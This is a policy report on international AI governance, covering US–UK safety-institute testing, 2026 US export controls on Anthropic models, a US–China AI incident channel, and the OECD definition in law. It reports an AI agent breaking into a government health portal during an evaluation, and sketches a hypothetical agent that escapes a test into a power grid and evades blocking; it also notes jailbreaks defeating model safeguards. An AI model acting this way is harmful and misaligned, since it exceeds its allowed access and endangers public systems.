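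Another argument for the institutes' work is that a limit on test scores cannot work without an agreed testing method. If the governments in the 2024 pilot had set a limit of 80 on SQuAD 2.0, the same model would have exceeded it in the United States but not in the United Kingdom or Singapore. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension, which is harmless, but a limit on a dangerous ability would have the same problem. How much effort testers put into eliciting a model's abilities can decide whether it passes, so this seemingly technical choice would become political once a law depended on it.

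Agreeing on test methods alone doesn't settle how governments should use the results. The Network's guide helps evaluators explain why two scores differ, but it lets them choose how much effort to put into drawing out a model's abilities and doesn't specify which score governments should act on. The members have not agreed on whether an evaluation should begin by explaining how the ability it measures could cause harm. Without that explanation, a minister who receives a reliable score of 60% has no agreed way to judge how dangerous the model is.

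## What do agreements between allied governments add?

Two closely allied governments can share things they would hesitate to give a larger group, such as confidential test results, expert staff and early access to AI models. The British and American AI institutes have gone furthest. Their partnership began with a memorandum in April 2024, and they had tested two unreleased models together by the end of that year. But the British side depends on the American one, because American companies build most of the models it wants to test. In 2026 the US government twice restricted foreign access to such models, and both times it relented within weeks.

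### Why work in pairs?

Governments work in pairs partly for secrecy. An unreleased model is a trade secret, and safety test records may show how to make it do something dangerous. If American testers found a prompt that got an unreleased model to write working attack code, publishing the prompt would help attackers, and sending it to nine other governments would increase the risk of a leak. One trusted partner could check the finding with its own tools and report back. The ten-member Network began its joint exercises with a model that anyone could download, so this problem did not arise.

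A memorandum between governments can settle how two institutes work together, but it does not oblige a company to give either of them a model. The British institute gets models before release under voluntary agreements with the companies that make them, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

### The US–UK memorandum of April 2024

The British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed the memorandum on 1 April 2024, five months after their governments had announced the two institutes. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises its terms. The institutes intended to:

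- develop a shared approach to evaluations, including methods, infrastructure and processes
- test at least one publicly accessible model together
- collaborate on technical safety research
- explore exchanges of staff
- share information from all their activities, as far as national laws and contracts allowed

The reference to contracts limits the promise to share information. If a company gives an institute a model on condition that the results stay private, the institute cannot share them without the company's consent. The summary contains no duty to provide model access and no procedure for settling disagreements. It does not mention shared access to unreleased models, although the British institute, AISI, describes the agreement on its website as one to "share model access".

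The two governments also planned to make similar arrangements with other countries and to work on international standards for testing. In the written statement *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (UK Parliament, 2024), Donelan said the institutes were already aligning their methods and would continue the work in existing international forums, including the Seoul summit.

### Two joint tests before release

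The institutes soon did more than the summary required. In August 2024 the American institute reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to new models before release. The British and American institutes then tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October, and o1, which OpenAI released in December. The institutes published a report on each model after its release.

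The institutes tested both models' knowledge of biology, hacking ability, and skill at software and AI development, and compared the results with those of models already on the market. o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best of the other models. The institutes also found that publicly known jailbreaks defeated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's built-in safeguards in most cases.

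The testers had little time and described their findings as preliminary. Neither institute had the power to delay a release, and both companies went ahead with theirs. Even so, two governments had examined the same unreleased models and published some of their findings, which the Network has not done in any of its three joint exercises.

### The 2025 technology deal

The partnership survived a change of government in both countries and new names for both institutes. On 18 September 2025 the two governments published a broader memorandum, the Technology Prosperity Deal, covering AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. According to the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership between the institutes, with an emphasis on exchanging good practice in measurement. techUK, the British technology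 industry's trade association, reports in its summary, *UK-US Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025), that the deal also provided for a ministerial working group within six months.

The deal tied this cooperation to trade. The business technology site Verdict reported that it was to take effect alongside progress on a separate US–UK economic agreement, and that either side could end it by written notice. American negotiators paused work on the deal in December 2025 because of disagreements over trade.

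The institutes continued to work with each other and with the companies. In the weeks before Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026, the US government and the British institute both tried to break the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The British institute also tested Mythos 5, which has the same underlying abilities but fewer restrictions and was available only to selected organisations.

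### June 2026: a legal order

On 12 June, shortly after the launch, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The order applied to foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, both inside the United States and abroad. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

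The administration said it feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that an American company had alerted senior officials to the problem. Researchers had reportedly bypassed the safeguards and gained access to advanced hacking abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

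Anthropic disputed that the problem was so serious. It said the letter contained no details of the concern, and that the demonstration it reviewed had uncovered only a few minor, known flaws. It added that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

The department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for specific exports. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds for the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's export regulations also allow it to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

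Both grounds were open to challenge. The department had previously treated model weights, but not models themselves, as something it could control. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also said that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. Congress was considering a bill to extend the department's powers to remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers doubted it already had them. Mayer Brown accepts that concern about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using that provision to restrict every foreign person worldwide. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told members of Congress at a July hearing that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P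 Global, 2026).

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick eased the order by allowing Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 "trusted partners". These companies and federal agencies were all based in the United States, although Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that losing the models had weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. On 30 June, he lifted the controls on both models.

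Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities review and test its future frontier models before release, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The company hoped this cooperation could become a template for global coordination. But its promise of early access was to the US government, and the settlement covered only the two models. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that the department could send a similar letter about another model.

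The order's wording was broad enough to cover the British institute's foreign staff, though the order was not aimed at the institute. In the House of Lords four days later, peers asked whether Britain had become too dependent on American decisions. One peer said the institute had found ways around the models' safeguards before launch and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The peer wanted the institute to have a legal power to delay a launch. The minister confirmed that the tests had taken place but did not offer to create such a power. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the exchange.

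### September 2026: a request to the companies

In August, ministers from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to work with industry on "timely access to frontier models", according to the Australian Department of Home Affairs (2026). On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving the British institute early access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that this was the first time an Anthropic model had gone through pre-release testing without the institute. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

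Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A US official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners.

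Unlike the June order, this was a request, and the reports do not mention a legal penalty for refusing it. Anthropic and OpenAI still had a strong reason to comply, because the government had shown in June that it could take a model off the market within hours. It is less clear whether the request explains the Mythos 5.1 decision. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* presents the decision as compliance with the request, whereas Bloomberg had reported that Anthropic gave the institute no reason for the decision.

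The same US official told Politico that prior review "has been our policy with every new frontier model". If so, the policy had not previously stopped the British institute from testing models before release. The institute had tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and de Zoete told the committee that it had also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* noted that Politico's story came a day after Australian officials revealed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June. The American government could reasonably argue that it needed time to patch its own systems against models with such abilities. But Britain also had reason to want early access, since attackers could use the same models against British systems.

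The White House dropped its request within about three weeks. The Telegraph reported the reversal on 11 October, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute would be able to test the most powerful models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan had lobbied for the change and credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together.

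Narayan named only one model that the institute was testing, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The two companies in Politico's report were Anthropic and OpenAI, so this example does not show that they had resumed sharing their models. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### What other pairs have produced

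Britain and Australia signed a memorandum between their AI institutes in May 2026. They agreed to track what frontier AI can do, particularly in cyberattacks, to share research and to develop good practice for testing, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *UK and Australia pact on AI security risks* (2026). Neither country is home to a major frontier developer, so the institutes can pool their expertise but still need foreign companies, and possibly the US government, to let them test new models early.

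Other partners have concentrated on documents. The EU and the United States agreed on a roadmap for trustworthy AI through their Trade and Technology Council, a forum of ministers and commissioners that began in 2021. In 2023 they published a shared list of 65 AI terms, which they revised in 2024. Also in 2023, Singapore and NIST published a "crosswalk" that matches the parts of Singapore's AI testing framework to those of NIST's risk management framework. A company that has followed one framework can use the crosswalk to see which parts of the other it has already covered.

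These documents are much less ambitious than testing an unreleased model. They do not show whether a particular system is dangerous, and the shared vocabulary did not stop the EU and the United States from regulating AI very differently. But they are public, so companies in any country can use them, and a government cannot later withdraw them as it can withdraw access.

### Fast and deep, for as long as both sides agree

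Supporters of bilateral agreements can point to their speed. Britain and the United States signed a memorandum within five months of announcing their institutes and had jointly tested an unreleased model within a year. The Council of Europe's AI convention, by contrast, took about two years to negotiate.

Early access has also had practical benefits. In April 2026 the British institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos and found that it could exploit security weaknesses. The UK government used what the institute had learned to advise companies on their defences before Mythos 5 and Fable 5 launched. The institute and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency, have published joint guidance on preparing for frontier AI. The American government gains a second team of experienced testers, at the best-funded public AI body of its kind.

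The main objection is that the arrangement lasts only as long as the American government wants it to. In June and September, British officials learned of changes in US policy that they had no formal right to challenge. As far as its published terms show, the 2024 memorandum did not protect them, and a stricter one might not have helped, since the United States could still have cited national security. Lobbying worked in October, but another administration, or the same one after another serious incident, could restrict access again. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* cites the June episode as evidence that decisions abroad can quickly cut off frontier AI.

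Most governments have no such arrangement, so their officials see only what the institutes choose to publish. When a member of Parliament asked in January 2026 which companies had provided models before release, Narayan replied that the British government does not give a "running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Secrecy allows companies to share unreleased models, but it may also leave countries outside the arrangement to decide whether to allow a model without the evidence that Britain and the United States have.

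Britain has begun looking for partners in a similar position. Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said in April 2026 that Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (ARY News, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). These countries could share the cost of testing and jointly press American companies for access. They would have more bargaining power than Britain alone because the companies want to sell in all of their markets, but the US government could still stop a model from leaving the US.

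## What have the United States and China agreed on?

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. By mid-November neither government had announced what would count as an incident or who would answer an alert. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Trump announced "joint guardrails" the next day without describing them. Neither government has promised the other access to its companies' models, the main benefit Britain gets from its partnership with the United States.

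### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first government-level talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, during Joe Biden's presidency. They issued no joint statement. The American side raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese side objected to American restrictions on Chinese technology companies.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments reported this in their accounts of the meeting. The agreement covered only the final decision, not AI systems that might detect a launch or recommend a response, and it included no way to check compliance.

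The Geneva talks did not become regular. Both countries endorsed the Bletchley and New Delhi summit declarations, but their own talks resumed only after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* reports that the two leaders agreed there to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. It would be the first under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

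Former American officials who supported the talks argued that safety discussions would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). China could learn similar things about the United States, so both sides have reason to attend but also to limit what they disclose.

The first session took place in New York on 20 September, during trade negotiations between US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), in India's The Tribune, puts the whole meeting at about eight hours. Bessent said the United States had proposed a notification mechanism for national security incidents, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on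 AI* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry described the session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism.

This arrangement gives the AI dialogue senior leadership and a regular forum, but also exposes it to trade disputes like the one that stalled the US–UK technology deal. The US–China trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

### What the September texts create

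Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards each government published its own summary of the results. The table compares what they wrote about AI, using the Chinese text in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) and the White House wording quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

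| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Alerts | Agreement to establish a channel for SI incidents | Agreement to establish a channel for AI incidents |
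| Terminology | Leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No mention of the term |

According to both texts, the governments would exchange views, meet again by the end of November and set up a channel for incidents. Neither summary contains a limit on AI development, a testing requirement or a deadline for the channel. These are political commitments in two parallel texts, and therefore soft law, and they are less detailed than the memorandum between Britain and the United States. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote on 25 September in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the leaders had finished their summit without a formal AI agreement.

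The main disagreement is over the name of the technology. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities, but Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. When asked about the term, a Chinese spokesperson said Beijing respected the American side's wording, according to *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*, a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. This polite reply does not confirm the White House's claim that the two leaders agreed to adopt the term. China's accounts of the later Shenzhen meeting still used "AI".

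The difference could matter once officials write detailed rules. If an "SI incident" meant only one involving a system more capable than humans, the channel would not cover most of today's incidents. The White House evidently means AI more broadly, but neither summary defines the scope.

The Chinese summary also includes a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, although a serious AI incident could involve both.

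### The "minimum guardrails" of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Some news outlets then reported that the two countries had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, a phrase from an interview Trump gave to NBC. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump thought it was good to have at least minimum guardrails but added that the leaders "didn't get into the definition".

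The next day, Trump told reporters at the White House that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that nobody had announced what these would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

The Chinese account does not mention guardrails. Xi called on both countries to strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state-run newspaper that drew on Xinhua's report. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) also found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese foreign ministry's account. "Minimum guardrails" is therefore Trump's description of a conversation, and no agreed text supports it.

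Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). He added that AI should not be allowed to carry out major military actions autonomously.

This would go much further than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is weaker. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks included it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, notes that the US administration has not explained how much human involvement is enough. Human involvement could mean that a commander approves a whole operation and leaves an AI system to choose the targets, or that a commander must confirm every strike.

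### Did the November exchange take place?

Trump and Xi's conversation in Shenzhen was separate from the working session their governments had promised for November. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two sides expected to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in charge, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary in September did not list these topics.

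Sharing test methods would be a significant step because China does not belong to the Network. American and Chinese officials could discuss the settings and scoring problems that the Network's members found, which would let them compare methods without sharing any company's model.

*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gave the session's date as 27 November and said the trade negotiators were preparing it. It is unclear whether the session took place, and no results are known. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

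### How an incident channel would have to work

The officials who build the channel first need to define an incident. The OECD's definition fits this purpose poorly because it depends on harm. It includes many local failures that would not concern the other government. It leaves out an AI agent that has broken into a power company's network but not yet damaged anything, though the other government would urgently want to know about that break-in. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an incident would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash.

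The officials also need a threshold for which incidents are serious enough to report. If each government reported everything that the OECD's monitor picks up from the news, the other would soon stop reading the reports. But a threshold that requires proof of major damage would delay the first message until it was too late to prevent the damage. One possible rule is to report any AI agent that enters the other country's critical infrastructure without permission, whether or not it has caused harm.

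Each side would then name a contact office. It would need staff on duty at all times, people who can read the other side's messages, and a backup connection in case a cyberattack disables the usual one. It would also need to reach private companies quickly, since they run most frontier models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert.

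The last requirement is a duty to answer alerts. If a government hears nothing for six hours, it cannot tell whether the other side is investigating, has missed the message or is hiding an attack. The two countries could agree, for example, to acknowledge every alert within an hour and send a first explanation within a day.

The American and Chinese armed forces have agreed on rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air. Their officers meet under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement to review how both sides apply those rules, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). They met in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai in November. American and Chinese pilots can therefore refer to the same rules after a dangerous encounter, while AI developers and security officials have no such shared rules.

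### An example: an AI agent in the power grid

Suppose engineers at a Chinese electricity company find an unknown program on the network that controls its substations. The program is copying files, adapting when they block it, and sending data to a server in the United States. It could be part of an American military operation, the work of a criminal using an American model, or a company's AI agent that has escaped from a test.

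The third possibility is realistic. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal in June 2026 during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records.

With a working channel, the two governments might handle the Chinese case like this:

1. The Chinese contact sends the time of the intrusion, the type of network and the address of the American server, and asks whether the US government recognises the program.
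2. The American contact acknowledges the message and asks the company that owns the server who is renting it.
3. The server's owner identifies an AI developer, which stops the agent and saves its records.
4. The American contact tells China what happened, and the Chinese engineers check whether the program has stopped.
5. The governments exchange enough technical detail to prevent a repeat.

The engineers' check is valuable because China can do it without trusting the United States. It would stop the immediate danger and give both governments time to investigate before either retaliated. But it would not prove that the intrusion was an accident, since a spy agency could also withdraw a discovered program.

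The two governments would have to be able to use the channel to ask questions as well as send notifications. Bessent has described it as a way for each government to report serious incidents involving its own models. In this example, the American government might not know that an American model was involved until China asked. A rule requiring alerts only from the model's home country would leave the Chinese contact waiting.

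The channel also depends on honesty. A government running a secret operation would have little reason to admit it, and if the other government caught it lying, that government would probably distrust later messages too. The two news reports describe an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who still considers a hotline a step in the right direction. LaRoche argues that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, either government could mistake a technical event for an attack.

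### Why the 1963 hotline is an imperfect model

The obvious precedent is the hotline for written messages that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The Tribune argues that it worked because both governments understood what a nuclear incident looked like, whereas there is no shared definition of an AI incident.

In 1971 the two superpowers moved from that understanding to a written agreement. They undertook to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could lead to nuclear war, and to give notice if their warning systems detected unidentified objects. The hotline was useful before the two sides had written down when they must use it, which suggests that the United States and China need not settle every definition before opening their channel.

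AI incidents are harder to recognise than nuclear ones, however. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, and few governments have the weapons to cause one. An AI agent can look like any other hacker, may belong to a company or an individual, and can remain in a network for weeks before anyone notices. Soviet and American leaders could also assume that the other government controlled its own nuclear weapons, but American and Chinese leaders cannot assume the same about every AI model in the other country, particularly models that anyone can download and run.

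### What limits would each government accept?

The Trump administration accepts talks about risks that both countries face but rejects calls from the industry to slow down, arguing that the United States has to stay ahead of China. Bessent said he was open to discussions on "avoiding shared risks" and expected them to cover both closed models and models with downloadable weights (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*).

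Trump's comments have been less consistent. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. During Xi's visit, Trump told journalists that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead, according to Al Bayan. At the APEC summit, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, though he acknowledged it had some bad elements that people needed to watch.

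The United States does not seem to object to all international standards. At the G7 summit in June, the administration and the heads of leading AI companies discussed a US-led effort to coordinate global AI standards, according to Curi and Caputo. Trump could accept a US-led arrangement even if he rejects a set of worldwide rules.

Xi has been more favourable to international rules. In July he called for shared governance rules and technical standards at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and in Washington he said that the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI under human control. But China also rejects a slowdown. When American technology leaders called for one in September, the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fear-mongering" and said everyone should promote the open and inclusive development of AI.

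The two governments agree on more than their speeches suggest. Both want to avoid an AI accident that leads to a conflict, and neither is prepared to slow its own companies to reduce the risk. A channel for communicating about AI incidents suits both because it does not restrict any model. The Tribune is more critical of Beijing, which it says seeks the moral high ground on governance "while conceding nothing on capability".

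The talks have also avoided chips, which are probably the most sensitive issue. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that American export controls were not on the agenda for the AI discussions in New York. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced further restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips through data centres abroad. China threatened countermeasures but did not mention the restrictions in its account of the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

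Cui Fan, an economist at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, thinks the United States wants both countries to manage the risks of AI while it keeps its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). If Chinese officials share this view, they may suspect that safety proposals are another way to hold Chinese companies back.

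### The World AI Cooperation Organization and Pax Silica

Each government has also built a group that does not include the other. China's is the World AI Cooperation Organization. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it. Xi had promoted the proposal at the 2025 APEC summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' meetings. Tanner and colleagues report that Chinese officials describe the organisation as a platform for countries to deepen cooperation on innovation.

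China has tied this diplomacy to practical help. At the July conference in Shanghai, its economic planning agency published examples of successful AI projects from more than 20 countries and an action plan on subjects including computing, open technology and security. Such help may appeal to governments that want AI services more than rules on severe risks. In the consultations before the UN's Global Dialogue, governments, unlike most other groups, put building countries' capacity ahead of safety.

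The American group, Pax Silica, focuses on supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths (metals used in many electronic products). The US State Department launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. Ten partners, including Argentina, Germany, the Netherlands and the EU, joined around its second summit in June 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 24. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a separate statement supporting AI policies that promote growth.

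Neither group sets standards for testing AI models. The Chinese organisation is still being set up, and its supporters have so far described broad areas of cooperation. The closest Chinese initiative on testing came from a different body, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. In July it invited organisations around the world to pool their benchmarks and their ability to evaluate models.

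Pax Silica may produce common rules for shipping hardware. The State Department plans to fund a digital platform that would record where semiconductors, AI equipment and critical minerals came from and speed up their customs clearance. A pilot would begin with Panama's ports and customs authorities. Countries that join the platform would need compatible records, which is a form of standardisation, but those records would not show whether an AI model was safe.

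The two groups could still influence later standards. Countries that buy chips, cloud services and training from one side may find it easier to adopt that side's test methods. India has joined Pax Silica and stayed out of the Chinese organisation, but it takes part in other forums with both the United States and China.

### Should two countries decide for everyone?

The Tribune complains that the United States and China have "built a private room for themselves" while other governments ask for wider control of frontier AI. It warns that talks about preventing conflict could become an effort to set rules for the rest of the world. If officials in Washington and Beijing choose a definition of an incident that suits them, other countries may later have to accept it because the largest developers already use it. Trump has added to this concern by portraying the two countries as the only leading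 players.

Supporters of two-way talks can reply that the United States and China have the most to discuss. The two countries hold most of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers, and both have nuclear weapons, so a misunderstanding between them could be far more dangerous than one between most other pairs of countries. Two governments can also agree on a contact list faster than the UN's 193 members can. Kelly and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before the first AI crisis.

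There is also little prospect of a broader deal between them. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the news agency AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He suggested that the two governments could start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information and build from there, but warned that distrust could still get in the way.

But a channel between the United States and China would not cover an incident between an American model and a third country. The OpenAI intrusion that LaRoche and others cite as a reason for a hotline affected Australia, which would need its own agreement with the United States or a wider system for sharing alerts. The Tribune urges India to use its commercial importance to both powers to help define "incident" and "capability threshold" before the two settle the terms between themselves.

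## Have the agreements changed laws or company conduct?

International agreements on AI have clearly influenced the wording of laws, but there is less evidence that they have changed what companies do. The EU, the Council of Europe and California all use definitions of AI drawn largely from the OECD's, and the EU's AI Act repeats a list of risks from the G7's Hiroshima code. Twelve of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments have published a safety framework, nine of them after the summit. But every company that later revised its framework loosened at least one commitment, and governments never produced the shared risk thresholds they had planned in Seoul.

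### What counts as an effect

An agreement has an effect if a law or a company's behaviour differs from what it would have been without the agreement. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so the evidence has to come from wording, dates and explicit references. Wording is the easiest to check. If legislators replace their own definition with one that a forum has just published, the forum is the likely source.

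Company conduct is harder to explain. A company may publish a safety framework because it promised to in Seoul, a law will soon require one, its customers ask about risk, or it had already planned to. By 2026 several of these motives applied at once. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from a US non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, reports that five leading developers published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the EU and the United States approached.

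Similarities between national AI rules and the OECD's principles don't prove that the principles influenced the rules. *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) matched 74 kinds of requirement in national AI rules to the principles. When the OECD moved its passages on risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle, the share of requirements that matched accountability rose by 8 percentage points to 32%, although the national rules hadn't changed.

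### The OECD definition in law

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, defined AI partly through a list of techniques, such as machine learning. EU legislators later dropped the list and adopted a definition close to the OECD's. The OECD had revised its definition a month before the legislators reached political agreement on the act in December 2023. Recital 12, part of the act's explanatory introduction, explains that the definition should align closely with the work of international organisations so that rules converge.

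The EU and the OECD probably influenced each other. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act already included "content" among the outputs of AI, two years before the OECD added the word to its definition, and most EU countries are also OECD members.

| Legal text | Core of the definition | Difference from the OECD's 2023 wording |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs | Includes autonomy in the definition itself; the OECD only notes that systems vary in autonomy |
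| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Same | Almost none |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | "Engineered or machine-based system" that can infer from its input how to generate outputs | Omits the examples of outputs |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (in force since January 2026) | AI-based system that infers outputs, such as predictions, for a given objective | Mixes the OECD's 2019 and 2023 wording |
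| Japan's AI promotion act (2025) | Technology that reproduces human abilities such as reasoning and judgement | Uses its own wording |

The OECD (2024) reported to its Council that the EU act and the Council of Europe convention had adopted its updated definition. California's wording probably came from the OECD indirectly, through NIST. NIST's 2023 risk management framework used the phrase "engineered or machine-based system" and credited the OECD and an ISO/IEC standard as its sources.

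These laws share a definition but differ in scope. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, while California's rules for frontier models start at 10²⁶. A model between the two figures could face the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models but none under California's frontier rules.

Governments have also used the OECD's principles in policy documents. By January 2024, 41 of the 46 governments then adhering to them had a national AI strategy, compared with only a few countries in 2017. South Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye told the OECD that they had drawn on the principles. These governments might have written strategies anyway because generative AI was spreading quickly, but the principles gave them a ready-made structure.

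### The EU Code of Practice and its sources

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, turns the AI Act's duties for these models into specific measures. Article 56(1) of the act requires drafters to take account of "international approaches", so they had a legal reason to consult texts from the forums. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives metrics from AI safety institutes and standards bodies as examples. Yoshua Bengio, one of the draft's chairs, also chairs the International AI Safety Report.

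The best evidence that the Hiroshima code influenced EU law is Recital 110 of the AI Act. It lists risks that "international approaches" have identified, including models "making copies of themselves" and an event whose effects spread to "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". The Hiroshima code, which the G7 published in October 2023 while the EU was still negotiating the act, uses the same wording for both risks. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the act as inspired by the Hiroshima code. This can be true only of the parts on general-purpose models, because the Commission had proposed the rest in 2021.

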